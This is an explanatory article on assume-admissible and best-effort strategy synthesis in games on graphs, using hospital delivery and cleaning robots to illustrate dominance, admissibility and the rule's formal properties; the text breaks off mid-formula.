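# Assume-admissible synthesis: what an agent can guarantee when other agents are assumed to play only undominated strategies

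## Games between agents, their objectives, and what it means to guarantee one

Assume-admissible synthesis is a method from theoretical computer science for computing how one agent should act among other agents that its designer does not control. It produces a strategy and a proof that the strategy achieves the agent's objective, provided that every other agent avoids strategies that are plainly worse than another one available to it.

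A hospital buys a delivery robot for corridors where a contractor's cleaning robots already operate. The hospital's engineers control only their own robot's code, and they want a proof, before the first delivery, that the medicine will arrive. They could write a program by hand and then check it, or they could use synthesis, in which they write only the specification and an algorithm either constructs a strategy that meets it or proves that none exists.

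Any such proof rests on some assumption about the other machines. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) explain in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* that most of the theory treats everything outside the system as a single opponent whose goal is to make the specification fail. They call this a "bold abstraction of reality", popular because it is simple and because a strategy that beats a hostile opponent beats any other opponent too. Van den Bos and Stoelinga (2023) make a similar complaint in *With a little help from your friends*. In controller design or software testing, unlike in chess, the other side does not try to make the task as hard as possible, and the designer does not know what it will do. The cleaning robots, for example, have their own goal, which is to clean floors.

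### Games on graphs

Computer scientists model these situations as games on graphs. A game has a finite set of states, each of which records the relevant facts, such as where the robots stand, which doors are open and whether the lift is free. In every state each player has at least one available move, and a transition function δ determines the next state. With two players, δ(s, a, b) = t means that if the first plays a and the second plays b in state s, the game moves to state t. The players then choose again in t, and play continues forever. Infinite play suits controllers and protocols, which have no natural last round. A game that does end can be modelled with a final state that leads only back to itself.

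A play is an infinite sequence of states that the moves can produce, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. A strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability distribution over moves, after every history. "Take the lift unless the cleaner has held it up twice already" and "toss a coin at each junction" could each be part of a strategy. A pure move is a move chosen with probability 1. In the model used in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017), every player sees the current state, but a history records only states. A player therefore learns what a co-player (any other agent in the same game) has just done only from the resulting state.

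In a turn-based game such as chess, one player's move alone decides the next state at each state. In a concurrent game, all players choose at the same time, without seeing the others' current choices, and their joint choice decides the next state. Two robots that reach a doorway at the same instant are in a concurrent game. Turn-based games are the special case in which only one player's choice matters at each state. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, consider the concurrent model natural for distributed systems, where the components' moves stay hidden until their combined effect appears.

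### Objectives

Each player has an objective, which is the set of infinite plays that count as a success for that player. In a zero-sum game, one player succeeds exactly when the other fails. In general, the objectives overlap, and a single play can satisfy every player, for example when the medicine arrives and the floors are clean.

A safety objective requires that the play never enter certain states. For example, the delivery robot must never enter the operating theatre. A reachability objective requires that the play visit a goal state at least once. For example, the medicine must eventually get to the ward. Each kind of objective is the negation of the other, so a player who wants to stop another from ever reaching a state has a safety objective.

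A Büchi objective requires the play to visit a goal state infinitely often. For example, a lift might have to keep returning to the ground floor. It fails if it returns a thousand times and then stays on the fifth floor for good, but the gaps between returns can be arbitrarily long because the objective sets no deadline. The objective is named after the logician Büchi, who introduced it for automata that read infinite words (*Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games*, 2016).

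Muller objectives are more general. The specification lists sets of states, and a play succeeds if the set of states it visits infinitely often is exactly one of those listed. Suppose a cleaning robot must either keep returning to ward A, ward B and the charging bay, or eventually stay in the bay forever. The list then has two entries, {ward A, ward B, bay} and {bay}. A robot that keeps moving between ward A and the bay but stops visiting ward B fails, because {ward A, bay} is not on the list. A Büchi objective is a Muller objective whose list contains every set that includes a goal state.

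Engineers rarely write such lists by hand. They usually specify these systems in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "now or later", X for "in the next state", and U for "until". The formula G(call → F nurse) requires that whenever a patient presses the call button, a nurse eventually comes.

All of these objectives are omega-regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise exactly the plays that satisfy them. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the play one state at a time, so it gives an algorithm a finite description of a condition on infinite plays. Objectives about averages, such as "keep the mean delivery time under ten minutes", are not omega-regular.

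### Two meanings of a guarantee

A strategy wins surely if every play that can occur under it satisfies the objective, whatever the co-players do. It wins almost surely if the play satisfies the objective with probability 1 against every choice of strategies by the co-players. The two notions are equivalent when all players use pure strategies, but they can differ when players randomise, and repeated matching pennies is the standard example.

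De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman illustrate this with a snowball game. In each round, the first player throws a snowball at the left or right window, and the second player simultaneously chooses which window to stand behind. If the choices match, the snowball hits and the first player reaches the goal. Otherwise, they play another round. A pure strategy for the first player determines each throw from the history. The second player sees the same history, so for any such strategy, the second player has a counter-strategy of always standing behind the other window.

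If the thrower tosses a fair coin before each throw, each throw hits with probability 1/2 wherever the second player stands. The probability of no hit in the first n rounds is then 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the thrower wins almost surely and needs two throws on average. But whatever the second player does, some sequence of coin tosses misses every time. Although that play has probability 0, it is still possible, so the thrower has no sure win, with or without the coin. This difference between winning almost surely and winning surely does not arise in turn-based games, where, as de Alfaro and colleagues point out, randomised strategies are no more powerful than deterministic ones.

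They also describe a weaker guarantee, called limit-sure winning. In a second snowball game, the first player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while the opponent holds a single snowball. If the player runs with a small probability p in each round, the opponent's one throw coincides with the run with probability at most p, so the player gets home with probability at least 1 − p. The player can make p as small as it likes but not zero, because then it would never run.

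Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure wins differ in how long the agent may have to wait to reach its goal. A sure win takes at most as many rounds as there are states. With an almost-sure win, the expected number of rounds is bounded but the actual number is not. With a limit-sure win, even the expected number is unbounded. The theory of assume-admissible synthesis for concurrent games covers sure and almost-sure wins.

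### Dominated, admissible and dominant strategies

Often no strategy wins against everything the co-players might do. The notion of a winning strategy is then no help in choosing a strategy, as van den Bos and Stoelinga observe. Some strategies are still clearly better than others, in a sense that dominance makes precise.

In this invented example, the delivery robot has three plans for getting upstairs, and the cleaning robot may behave in three ways. Each cell gives the result for the delivery robot.

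| Delivery robot's plan | Cleaner occupies the lift | Cleaner blocks the ramp | Cleaner stays in its bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lift | lose | win | win |
| Take the ramp | win | lose | win |
| Set off only if the cleaner is in its bay | lose | lose | win |

The cautious plan in the last row and the plan of taking the lift both lose when the cleaner occupies the lift, and both win when the cleaner stays in its bay. When the cleaner blocks the ramp, only the lift plan wins. The lift plan therefore wins whenever the cautious plan does, and in one further case, so it dominates the cautious plan. In general, a strategy σ′ dominates a strategy σ if σ′ wins against every co-player behaviour against which σ wins, and against at least one against which σ does not. With several co-players, a "behaviour" is one strategy for each of them.

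The ramp plan also dominates the cautious plan, because it does better in the first column and no worse in the others. Neither the ramp plan nor the lift plan dominates the other, since the ramp plan does better in the first column, the lift plan does better in the second, and they tie in the third. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it, and nothing in the table dominates either of these plans. The robot therefore has two admissible plans, and admissibility gives no reason to prefer one of them.

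Dominance is a stronger condition. A dominant strategy wins against every behaviour that some strategy wins against. Each column of the table contains a win, so a dominant plan would have to win in all three, and none does. If the ramp closes for repairs, the robot loses its second plan. No remaining plan then wins in the first column, and the lift plan wins in the other two. The lift plan is now dominant, but it is not a winning strategy, because it still loses if the cleaner occupies the lift.

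If a player has a winning strategy, its admissible strategies are exactly its winning strategies, since a winning strategy dominates every strategy that ever loses. If a player has a dominant strategy, every admissible strategy wins in exactly the same cases as the dominant one. Admissibility therefore matters mainly when a player has neither. Brenguier and colleagues note that in games with omega-regular objectives where all players see the state, a player always has an admissible strategy but may have no dominant one.

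Game theorists would call the relation defined here weak dominance, because it allows ties. Strict dominance requires the better strategy to do better against every behaviour of the others. A small payoff table in Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues' *Games on Graphs* (2023) shows the difference. The first player chooses between A and B, and the second between C and D. Against C, B gives the first player 4 and A gives 3. Against D, both give 0. So B dominates A weakly but not strictly, because the two tie against D.

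When the only results are win and lose, strict dominance is almost useless. One strategy strictly dominates another only if it wins in every column and the other loses in every column. Strict dominance can therefore rule out only strategies that always lose, and only for a player that has a winning strategy. In the hospital table it rules out nothing, not even the cautious plan.

Admissibility means avoiding weakly dominated strategies. The concept comes from classical game theory, where Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, among others, studied it as a requirement of rational play (*Admissibility in Games*, 2008). Berwanger extended it to infinite games on graphs in 2007, and Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas then analyzed the computational complexity of the resulting problems (*The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, 2013).

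### The value of a history

The hospital table has three rows, but a game on a graph usually has infinitely many strategies, so no algorithm can compare them all in pairs. An algorithm can instead work out how good a player's position is after a given history, and for win/lose objectives three values are enough. A history has value 1 for a player if the player can force a win from there, 0 if the player cannot force a win but can still win with the other players' help, and −1 if the player cannot win even with their help.

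At the start of its trip the delivery robot has value 0, because no plan wins in every column but each wins in some. Once the medicine is on the ward the value is 1, and if the vial breaks on the way it is −1. A player can never raise its value from 0 to 1 by its own move alone. If it had a move that did this whatever the co-players did, it could already force a win, and its value would already be 1. A player can, however, lower its value without the others' involvement, sometimes with one careless move.

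The value also depends on which guarantee is required. Before any snowball has hit, the thrower at the two windows has value 1 if winning almost surely is enough, because the thrower can use the coin. If only a sure win counts, the value is 0, because the thrower cannot force a hit, but always throwing left does hit an opponent who steps behind the left window. Each player has its own values, so the same history may have value 1 for the delivery robot and −1 for the cleaner.

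Three values are not enough when payoffs are numerical. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) assigns two main numbers to each history: the most the player can guarantee in the worst case, and the most it can get if all the other players help. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) correspond to the values 1, 0 and −1 in the simpler scheme.

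Value 0 covers both a robot that needs the cleaner to step aside once and one that needs it to step aside at every door. For reachability objectives, van den Bos and Stoelinga distinguish such cases by counting the rounds in which the player would have to choose the co-player's move as well as its own to be certain of reaching the goal. They also show that the class of strategies that need the least help differs from the class of admissible strategies.

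## Assuming nothing about the other agents

The most cautious way to choose a strategy is to accept only one that wins against every behaviour of the co-players. The hospital's engineers then do not have to know what the cleaning robots are for, whether their software is any good, or whether the contractor will replace it next month, because the proof covers every sequence of moves they could make. It also covers cleaning robots that break down, that an intruder controls, or that work together against the delivery robot. Unlike a rule that relies on the co-players' goals or good sense, this one still holds if the engineers misjudge either. It fails only if the model of the game is wrong, for example if a cleaning robot can climb stairs and the model has no such move.

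Assuming nothing about the other agents also has no drawback when a win/lose game has a strategy that wins whatever they do. The winning strategies are then the only admissible ones, so a designer who made stronger assumptions but still refused dominated strategies would choose one of them anyway.

Such a strategy often does not exist. In the hospital table, every plan loses in at least one column, so a synthesis algorithm given that problem reports that the specification is unrealisable and returns no strategy. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, call this an all-or-nothing paradigm and instead try to satisfy as many of the designer's objectives as possible. Another approach is to keep the original objective, still assume nothing about the co-players, and look for the best attempt available.

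### Best effort from a losing state

A losing state is one from which the player cannot force a win. The classical theory treats all strategies from such a state as equally good, including giving up. *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) gives two reasons for distinguishing between these strategies. First, the "opponent" is often not competing, as van den Bos and Stoelinga also note, and may even help. Second, engineers often give the opponent more moves in the model than the real one has. Extra moves for the opponent can destroy a player's winning strategy but never create one, so a state that is losing in the model can be winnable in practice.

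One could rank strategies from a losing state by supposing that the opponent moves at random and maximising the probability of winning. Faella used two small games to show what goes wrong. In one, the player has to return to a home state infinitely often. Each round it can try again or quit, and when it tries, the opponent can either let it back or end its chances for good. Against random moves the player's luck runs out with probability 1, so trying and quitting both score zero, although only trying can ever succeed. In the other game, two routes reach the goal with probability 1 against a random opponent, but only the direct route gets there whatever the opponent does. The ranking misses that difference too. (Best effort against chance moves whose probabilities nobody knows is a separate problem.)

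Faella proposed admissible strategies instead, which handle both games correctly and need no assumption about how the opponent moves. He proved that in a two-player turn-based game, a strategy is admissible exactly when, at every history it can reach, it forces a win if the player can force one (value 1), and wins against at least one behaviour of the opponent if the player can win only with the opponent's help (value 0).

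The proof shows why such a weak condition is enough. Suppose that σ passes both tests, and that a rival σ′ wins against some opponent that beats σ. The two plays first differ at a history where the player is to move. That history must have value 0, because with value 1 σ would have won, and with value −1 σ′ could not have won. A different opponent could act the same way up to that history, then help the player after σ's move and obstruct the player after σ′'s move. Against this opponent σ wins and σ′ loses, so σ′ does not dominate σ. Conversely, a strategy that fails a test at some history is dominated, because the player could switch to a better continuation there and change nothing elsewhere.

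### Doing one's best is no harder than giving up

Later work studied the idea as best-effort synthesis, mostly for linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. LTLf has the same operators as ordinary linear temporal logic, but its formulas describe finite sequences, which suits tasks that end, such as a single delivery. In *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin showed that computing a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete for both the finite and infinite versions of the logic, as is ordinary synthesis. The worst-case running time therefore grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formulas, and the problem is as hard as any other that can be solved within such a bound.

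*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) describes the algorithm for best-effort synthesis as a combination of games on one graph. The graph comes from translating the formulas into automata, which causes the double-exponential growth. The remaining steps take time polynomial in the size of the graph. The algorithm computes the states from which the agent can force a win and a strategy for doing so. It then computes a second strategy, assuming the environment cooperates. The final strategy follows the first in winning states and the second everywhere else. Ordinary synthesis also needs the translation and the first strategy, so best-effort synthesis adds only the computation of the second.

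Unlike a winning strategy, a best-effort strategy always exists, so the algorithm always finds one. In De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu's experiments, the fastest of three implementations even outperformed leading tools that look only for winning strategies. This is presumably because of how it builds its automata, since finding a best-effort strategy is no easier than finding a winning one.

These methods do let the designer restrict what the environment can do. If the cleaning robots cannot enter ward C, the engineers can write that as a formula, and the algorithm then compares strategies only against behaviours that satisfy it. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) allows several such descriptions at once, even contradictory ones. The designer need not specify what the co-players want or whether they pursue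 it sensibly.

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) reports this ordering and a local test for dominance. A strategy is dominant if, whenever the agent must choose at a history of value 0, the strategy's move is the only one that keeps success possible. The delivery robot's plan to take the lift fails this test while the ramp is open, because the robot could also succeed by taking the ramp. The plan passes once the ramp closes.

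The same work uses best effort as a standard of blame. In its example, a robot looks after a plant and decides in the morning and again in the afternoon whether to water it, without knowing whether it will rain. If the plant dies and a strategy that dominates the robot's own would have saved it, the robot is to blame. Not knowing the weather is no excuse, because the dominating strategy would have done at least as well in any weather.

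### A robot, a person and a bin

A robot arm has to grasp a bin in a workspace shared with a person. The person can move the bin before the gripper closes, so no strategy guarantees the grasp. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, use this example to argue that the robot should keep trying. They don't assume that they know the person's objective or that the person plays admissibly, and they also account for the energy the robot uses. The robot and the person take turns. Each robot action has a positive cost, and the person's actions cost nothing because the model covers only the robot's interests. The cost of a play is the total until the robot reaches its goal, or infinity if it never does.

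Every history h and robot strategy σ then have two costs:

- The cooperative cost cVal(h, σ) is the total if the person acts so as to make it as low as possible.
- The adversarial cost aVal(h, σ) is the total if the person acts so as to make it as high as possible.

Without the σ, cVal(h) and aVal(h) are the lowest cooperative cost and the lowest adversarial cost that any robot strategy achieves from h. For the bin, cVal is finite and aVal is infinite, a combination that corresponds to value 0 in the win/lose scheme.

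One strategy now dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less. Muvvala and colleagues proved that σ is admissible exactly when, at every history h where the robot has to move, one of two conditions holds. The first is that cVal(h, σ) < aVal(h), which means the robot may finish at a lower cost than it could have guaranteed. The second is that σ costs exactly aVal(h) whatever the person does, and no strategy with the same guarantee could cost less.

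This condition is weak when nothing can be guaranteed. If aVal is infinite throughout, as with the bin, any strategy that always leaves some chance of success satisfies it. A robot that waves its arm before each attempt is therefore as admissible as one that reaches straight for the bin. The direct strategy does not dominate the wasteful one, because the person could conceivably cooperate only when the robot waves.

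In the win/lose setting, an admissible strategy for reaching a goal can depend on the current state alone. With costs, the robot may also have to remember which options it passed up on the way. In Muvvala and colleagues' counterexample, two routes lead to the same junction, where the robot chooses between two branches. On one route, the robot has passed up a guaranteed way to reach the goal at a lower cost than the best it can still achieve along one of the branches, so taking that branch is dominated. On the other route, it has passed up no such guarantee, and both branches are admissible. An algorithm therefore cannot simply work backwards from the goal and fix one move per state. Their algorithm takes an energy budget, unrolls the game into a tree of histories, counts every play that exceeds the budget as a failure, and checks the condition along each branch of the tree. For a fixed budget,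 this takes polynomial time.

Admissible strategies can also be too optimistic. In another of the paper's small games, the robot can guarantee that it reaches its goal. Three of its strategies compare as follows, with descriptive names that are not the paper's.

| Strategy | Worst-case cost | Certain to reach the goal | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly route | 10 | yes | no |
| Flexible route | 10 | yes | yes |
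| Gamble | infinite | no | yes |

The flexible route dominates the costly one, since it has the same worst case, never costs more and sometimes costs less. The gamble costs only 1 if the other player helps, which is less than the flexible route's minimum cost. When strategies are compared by cost, that one case is enough to make the gamble admissible, even though the other player can keep the robot going round in a loop forever. In a win/lose game, the gamble would be dominated because it gives up a certain win.

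Muvvala and colleagues correct this by asking for an admissible winning strategy. Such a strategy is admissible and has a finite worst-case cost at every history from which some strategy has one. The robot may still act in the hope of help, but once it can guarantee success, it must preserve that guarantee. In the table, only the flexible route qualifies. An admissible winning strategy always exists, even when the robot cannot guarantee success from the start. In that case, the strategy behaves like any other admissible strategy until the robot can guarantee success. An admissible winning strategy can need memory, and computing all such strategies takes the same order of time as computing all the admissible ones.

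Two gridworld examples show how the strategies differ. A robot and another agent take turns to move one square, and the robot must reach a goal while avoiding lava and the other agent. In the first layout, the robot can guarantee success with a budget of 12 steps by taking a detour. The admissible winning strategy commits to this detour, while a merely admissible one need not. With a budget of 5 steps, the robot can only set off and rely on the other agent's cooperation. In the second layout, the robot can force a win from its starting square, but some admissible strategies move west and give up this certainty. The admissible winning strategy goes north, and takes a shorter path if the other agent stays in its corner. Plain best-effort synthesis would not distinguish the shorter path from the longer one, since both win.

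In one task, a robot arm had to build an arch from two boxes with a third box or a cylinder on top. A person could put blocks back where they came from, so the robot had no winning strategy. The admissible strategies kept rebuilding with either block on top, although moving the cylinder used twice as much energy. Muvvala and colleagues got the robot to commit to the box by choosing the strategies with the best worst case and, among those, the lowest cooperative cost. In a second task, the arm could put a box in an area that only it could reach, or save energy by using an area that the person could also reach. The admissible winning strategy used the extra energy to put the box in the area only the arm could reach. The admissible strategy used the shared area and succeeded because the person cooperated, though the person could have forced a failure. These demonstrations illustrate the strategies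 with cooperation supplied, so they don't measure how often people cooperate.

### The assumption that a best-effort strategy needs

A best-effort strategy does not guarantee that the agent will meet its objective. If the person moves the bin every time, the robot never grasps it, and the theory does not assign a probability to that. Until the agent reaches a history from which it can force a win, it depends on help from its co-players that it has no reason to expect. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the co-players' behaviour ever brings the agent to such a history, the strategy will force the win.

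*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) studies which assumptions about the environment would make an unrealisable specification realisable. An assumption is a set of infinite plays, and it is sufficient if some strategy meets the specification on every play it can produce within that set. A larger set is a weaker assumption, so the resulting system can cope with more situations.

Some sufficient assumptions are useless. Assuming that the specification will be met makes any strategy correct. Assuming that the delivery robot eventually leaves its bay lets the robot count as correct without delivering anything, because it can make the assumption false by never leaving. Brenguier excludes assumptions of the second kind by considering only ensurable ones, which the environment can make true whatever the controller does. An ensurable assumption is optimal if it is sufficient and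 no weaker ensurable assumption is sufficient.

Brenguier proved that optimal ensurable assumptions correspond to admissible strategies. Each admissible strategy yields such an assumption, which consists of all plays except those on which the strategy loses and those that pass through a point from which it can no longer win. Every optimal ensurable assumption arises from some admissible strategy in this way. An admissible strategy therefore relies on a minimal assumption about the environment, since no other strategy can win under a strictly weaker assumption of this kind. The result does not require the environment to be rational or its objective to be known.

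Brenguier's example is a sender on a network that loses packets. The sender must transmit a packet marked 0 until it receives an acknowledgement for 0, then a packet marked 1 until it receives one for 1, and keep alternating forever. No strategy wins, because the network might lose every packet from some point on. An admissible strategy is to resend the current packet until its acknowledgement arrives, which is essentially the alternating-bit protocol, a classical method for unreliable connections. The matching assumption is that a packet sent again and again will eventually be acknowledged. An engineer might have started with a much stronger assumption, such as that the network never loses two packets in a row, but a system built on it would have no guarantee once that happened. Brenguier also gives an algorithm that weakens such an initial assumption to an optimal one.

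If the agent has a dominant strategy, there is only one optimal ensurable assumption. Otherwise there can be infinitely many, none weaker than another. In one of Brenguier's games, the controller can wait any number of rounds before making its only attempt, which succeeds if the environment gives the right input in that round. Waiting three rounds and waiting four are both admissible, but each requires the right input in a different round. Brenguier lets the designer choose among such assumptions by supplying scenarios, which are example plays that the finished system must allow.

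The delivery robot faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its lift plan works only if the cleaner keeps out of the lift, and its ramp plan works only if the cleaner keeps off the ramp. To choose between them, the engineers would need to know something about what the cleaner is likely to do.

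## Assuming the other agents play only undominated strategies

The engineers may not know how the contractor programmed the cleaning robot, but they probably know what it is for. Suppose its objective is to clean the ramp. It succeeds if it goes to the ramp and fails if it occupies the lift or stays in its bay, whatever the delivery robot does. Going to the ramp therefore dominates the other two behaviours. If the cleaner avoids dominated strategies, it will block the ramp while it cleans, so the delivery robot should take the lift. Best effort alone gave no reason to prefer the lift plan to the ramp plan.

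Brenguier and colleagues built a synthesis rule on the assumption that each agent has its own objective and plays an admissible (undominated) strategy, since an agent loses nothing by avoiding dominated ones. A designer who instead treats every other agent as hostile may find no solution, even though one exists when the others' objectives are taken into account.

This assumption excludes some behaviours but does not predict which of the remaining ones an agent will choose or how likely each is. It also does not require the agent to have beliefs about the others, since the game graph and the agent's own objective determine which of its strategies are dominated. The designer must know that objective, however. If the cleaner's job were to clean the lift, the designer would use the same reasoning to send the delivery robot up the ramp.

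### The two clauses

Write φᵢ for the objective of player i. A strategy σᵢ satisfies the assume-admissible rule if

1. σᵢ is admissible, and
2. σᵢ wins against every combination of admissible strategies of the co-players.

The rule has a solution for the whole game if every player has such a strategy. Engineers who build only one agent need only that agent's strategy. In the ramp example, the lift plan satisfies both clauses, while the ramp plan satisfies only the first.

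A strategy that wins whatever the other agents do satisfies both clauses, because winning strategies are admissible. The designer can also apply the rule to untrusted co-players, such as an intruder, or ones without aims, such as the weather, by giving them an objective that every play satisfies. None of their strategies is then dominated, so under clause 2 the agent must win against anything they do. If every co-player has such an objective, the rule becomes the ordinary worst-case requirement.

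*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) relates the rule to iterated elimination, a procedure that repeatedly deletes the strategies that are dominated among those remaining. The rule corresponds roughly to the first round. The hospital's engineers assume that the cleaner avoids dominated strategies, but not that the cleaner expects the same of their robot.

Other researchers have used the rule with an environment "objective" that describes how the environment usually behaves. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015) considers winning against every environment too strict a requirement for most applications. It takes a set of likely plays as the environment's objective and looks for a controller that satisfies the assume-admissible rule with respect to that objective.

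### Why all the players win together

If every player uses a strategy that satisfies both clauses, the resulting play satisfies all the players' objectives, even though neither clause explicitly requires this. For any player i, the co-players' strategies are all admissible by clause 1. By clause 2, σᵢ wins against all admissible strategies, so it wins against these.

The proof uses clause 1, and the paper's appendix has a counterexample showing what can happen without it. In a hospital version, the delivery robot can take an open corridor or go to a door that only the cleaner can open. If it takes the corridor, both robots achieve their objectives. At the door, both succeed if the cleaner opens it and fail if the cleaner jams it.

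Going to the door is dominated, because the corridor always works. Jamming the door is dominated too, because opening it does at least as well in either case. Yet both strategies satisfy clause 2. Going to the door wins against the cleaner's only admissible strategy, which is to open it. A cleaner that would jam the door wins against the robot's only admissible strategy, which is to take the corridor and never come to the door. If the two robots play these dominated strategies against each other, both fail.

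Clause 1 never rules out every strategy that satisfies clause 2. Berwanger proved in 2007 that in these games every dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one. If a dominated strategy satisfies clause 2, the admissible strategy that dominates it wins whenever it does, and so satisfies both clauses. A player's own guarantee against admissible co-players needs only clause 2, but the co-players' guarantees depend on this player's strategy being admissible, which clause 1 ensures.

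### Strategies that separate teams can choose

Two robots approach each other in a narrow corridor. Each must choose, at the same moment and without a signal, whether to keep to its own left or its own right. They pass if both keep left or both keep right. But if one team programs its robot to keep left and the other team programs its robot to keep right, the robots collide.

A set of strategy combinations is rectangular if it has the form Σ₁ × Σ₂ × … × Σₙ, with one set of strategies for each player, so that each player can choose its own part independently. The set of working combinations in the corridor is not rectangular, but the solutions of the assume-admissible rule always form a rectangular set. Both clauses of the rule compare a player's strategy with the sets of admissible strategies, which depend only on the game. Whether σᵢ satisfies the clauses therefore does not depend on what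 the other players have chosen.

Brenguier and colleagues also proved that if any group of players in a solution switches to other admissible strategies, every player outside the group still wins, even if the new strategies don't satisfy clause 2. This is because each remaining player's strategy already had to win against all admissible strategies. The players who switched may lose. For example, if the delivery robot changed from the lift plan to the ramp plan, which is also admissible, the cleaner would still clean its ramp, but the medicine would not arrive.

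These properties are useful when separate teams build the agents. The hospital and the contractor must agree on the game graph and the objectives, but they don't have to share code or coordinate their strategies. The contractor can install new software without telling anyone, and the hospital's proof still holds as long as the new strategy is admissible for the same objective and the cleaner has no new moves. Most of the rules based on equilibria or contracts are not rectangular, so they require the teams to settle on a particular combination of strategies.

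Rectangularity also limits what the rule can solve. In the narrow corridor, keeping left and keeping right are both admissible, and neither wins against both. The rule therefore has no solution, although a simple convention would prevent every collision. The teams can recover a solution by writing the convention into the objectives. If each robot's objective becomes "get past while keeping left", keeping right always fails and is dominated. Keeping left is then the only admissible strategy, and it wins when both robots use it.

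More generally, whenever some combination of strategies satisfies all the objectives, the teams can strengthen them until the rule has a solution. In the extreme case, every objective allows only the same single play. But the teams then have to agree on that play in advance, which is still coordination.

### A game with three states

A game from the same paper, with states s₁, s₂ and s₃, shows how the rule works when the play never ends. Player 1 wants to visit s₂ infinitely often, and player 2 wants to visit s₁ infinitely often. Once the play enters s₃, it stays there.

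For example, two robots might share a trolley. In s₁ the trolley is in the pharmacy, and player 1, the pharmacy robot, decides what happens to it. In s₂ it is on the ward, and player 2, the ward robot, decides. In s₃ it has fallen down the stairs and neither robot can retrieve it. The pharmacy robot has to keep supplying the ward, and the ward robot has to keep returning the trolley for refilling. The trolley starts in the pharmacy.

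| State | Who chooses | Possible next states | Value for player 1 | Value for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (pharmacy) | player 1 | s₁, s₂, s₃ | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ (ward) | player 2 | s₁, s₃ | 0 | 0 |
| s₃ (stairs) | no choice | s₃ | −1 | −1 |

Neither player can force a win. Player 1 has to send the trolley to the ward, where player 2 could push it down the stairs. Player 2 needs the trolley in the pharmacy, where player 1 could do the same.

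A move is value-preserving for a player if it does not lower that player's value. An admissible strategy uses only value-preserving moves. Each move into s₃ lowers the value of the player who makes it from 0 to −1, so no admissible strategy uses either move. Player 2 then has only the move from s₂ to s₁ left, so its only admissible strategy is to return the trolley every time.

In s₁, player 1 can still either send the trolley to the ward or keep it for another round. Keeping it never lowers the value, but a strategy that at some point keeps the trolley forever is dominated. Such a strategy certainly loses from then on, whereas one that sends the trolley out again wins if player 2 keeps returning it. The admissible strategies for player 1 are therefore exactly those that avoid the stairs and keep the trolley for only finitely many rounds on each visit. There are infinitely many of them, because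 the wait can be any finite length and can differ between visits.

If both players use admissible strategies, the trolley goes back and forth forever and both achieve their objectives. Each player depends on the other to keep the trolley off the stairs. Player 2 would succeed even if player 1 kept the trolley forever, because the play would then visit s₁ in every round. The guarantee also depends on player 2's objective, since player 2 might have no reason to avoid the stairs if that objective did not involve visiting s₁.

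The general theory also requires the concept of a help state. A help state for a given player is a state of value 0 for that player in which another player chooses the next state, and at least two of the possible next states have value 0 or 1 for the given player. For player 2, s₁ is a help state, because player 1 can move to s₁ or s₂ and player 2 can still win from either. For player 1, s₂ is not a help state, because the only next state from which player 1 can still win is s₁.

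Help states determine when an admissible strategy can produce a losing play without the value ever changing. If the play keeps passing through help states, the co-players repeatedly had another choice that might have led to a win, so the player's strategy may be admissible and have lost only because of their choices. If the play has no more help states after some point, the co-players have only one choice at each step that leaves the player any chance of winning. If they make that choice every time and the player still loses, its strategy could not have won from that point and is dominated. In the trolley game, player 1 has no help states, so an admissible strategy for player 1 has to send the trolley out infinitely often unless player 2 pushes the trolley down the stairs.

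### From admissible strategies to an ordinary game

The algorithm for turn-based games expresses these observations as formulas. It applies to objectives that depend only on long-run behavior, such as Büchi and Muller objectives, so the value of a history depends only on its last state. An engineer can convert reachability and safety objectives to this form by recording in each state whether the play has already reached the goal or a forbidden state.

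First, the algorithm computes every player's value in every state. It finds the states of value 1 by solving a game in which that player faces all the others as a single opponent. It finds the states of value −1 by checking where the player's objective cannot be achieved even if all the players cooperate. The remaining states have value 0. From these values, it derives the value-preserving moves Eᵢ and the help states Hᵢ of each player i.

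Write V₁ and V₀ for the sets of states with value 1 and value 0 for player i, and G(Eᵢ) for the condition that player i makes only value-preserving moves. In temporal logic, GF means "infinitely often". The plays that can occur when player i uses an admissible strategy, whatever the others do, are exactly those that satisfy

Φᵢ = G(Eᵢ) ∧ (GF V₁ → φᵢ) ∧ (GF V₀ → (φᵢ ∨ GF Hᵢ)).

If player i never lowers its own value, the play eventually stays among states of a single value. If that value is 1, the second part of the formula requires the player to win, because it could otherwise stay forever in states where it can force a win without ever doing so. If the value stays at 0, the third part requires the play either to satisfy the objective or to pass through help states infinitely often. If a co-player's move has lowered the value to −1, the formula requires nothing more.

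The algorithm next combines these formulas into a new objective for player i:

Ωᵢ = Φᵢ ∧ ((Φⱼ for every co-player j) → φᵢ).

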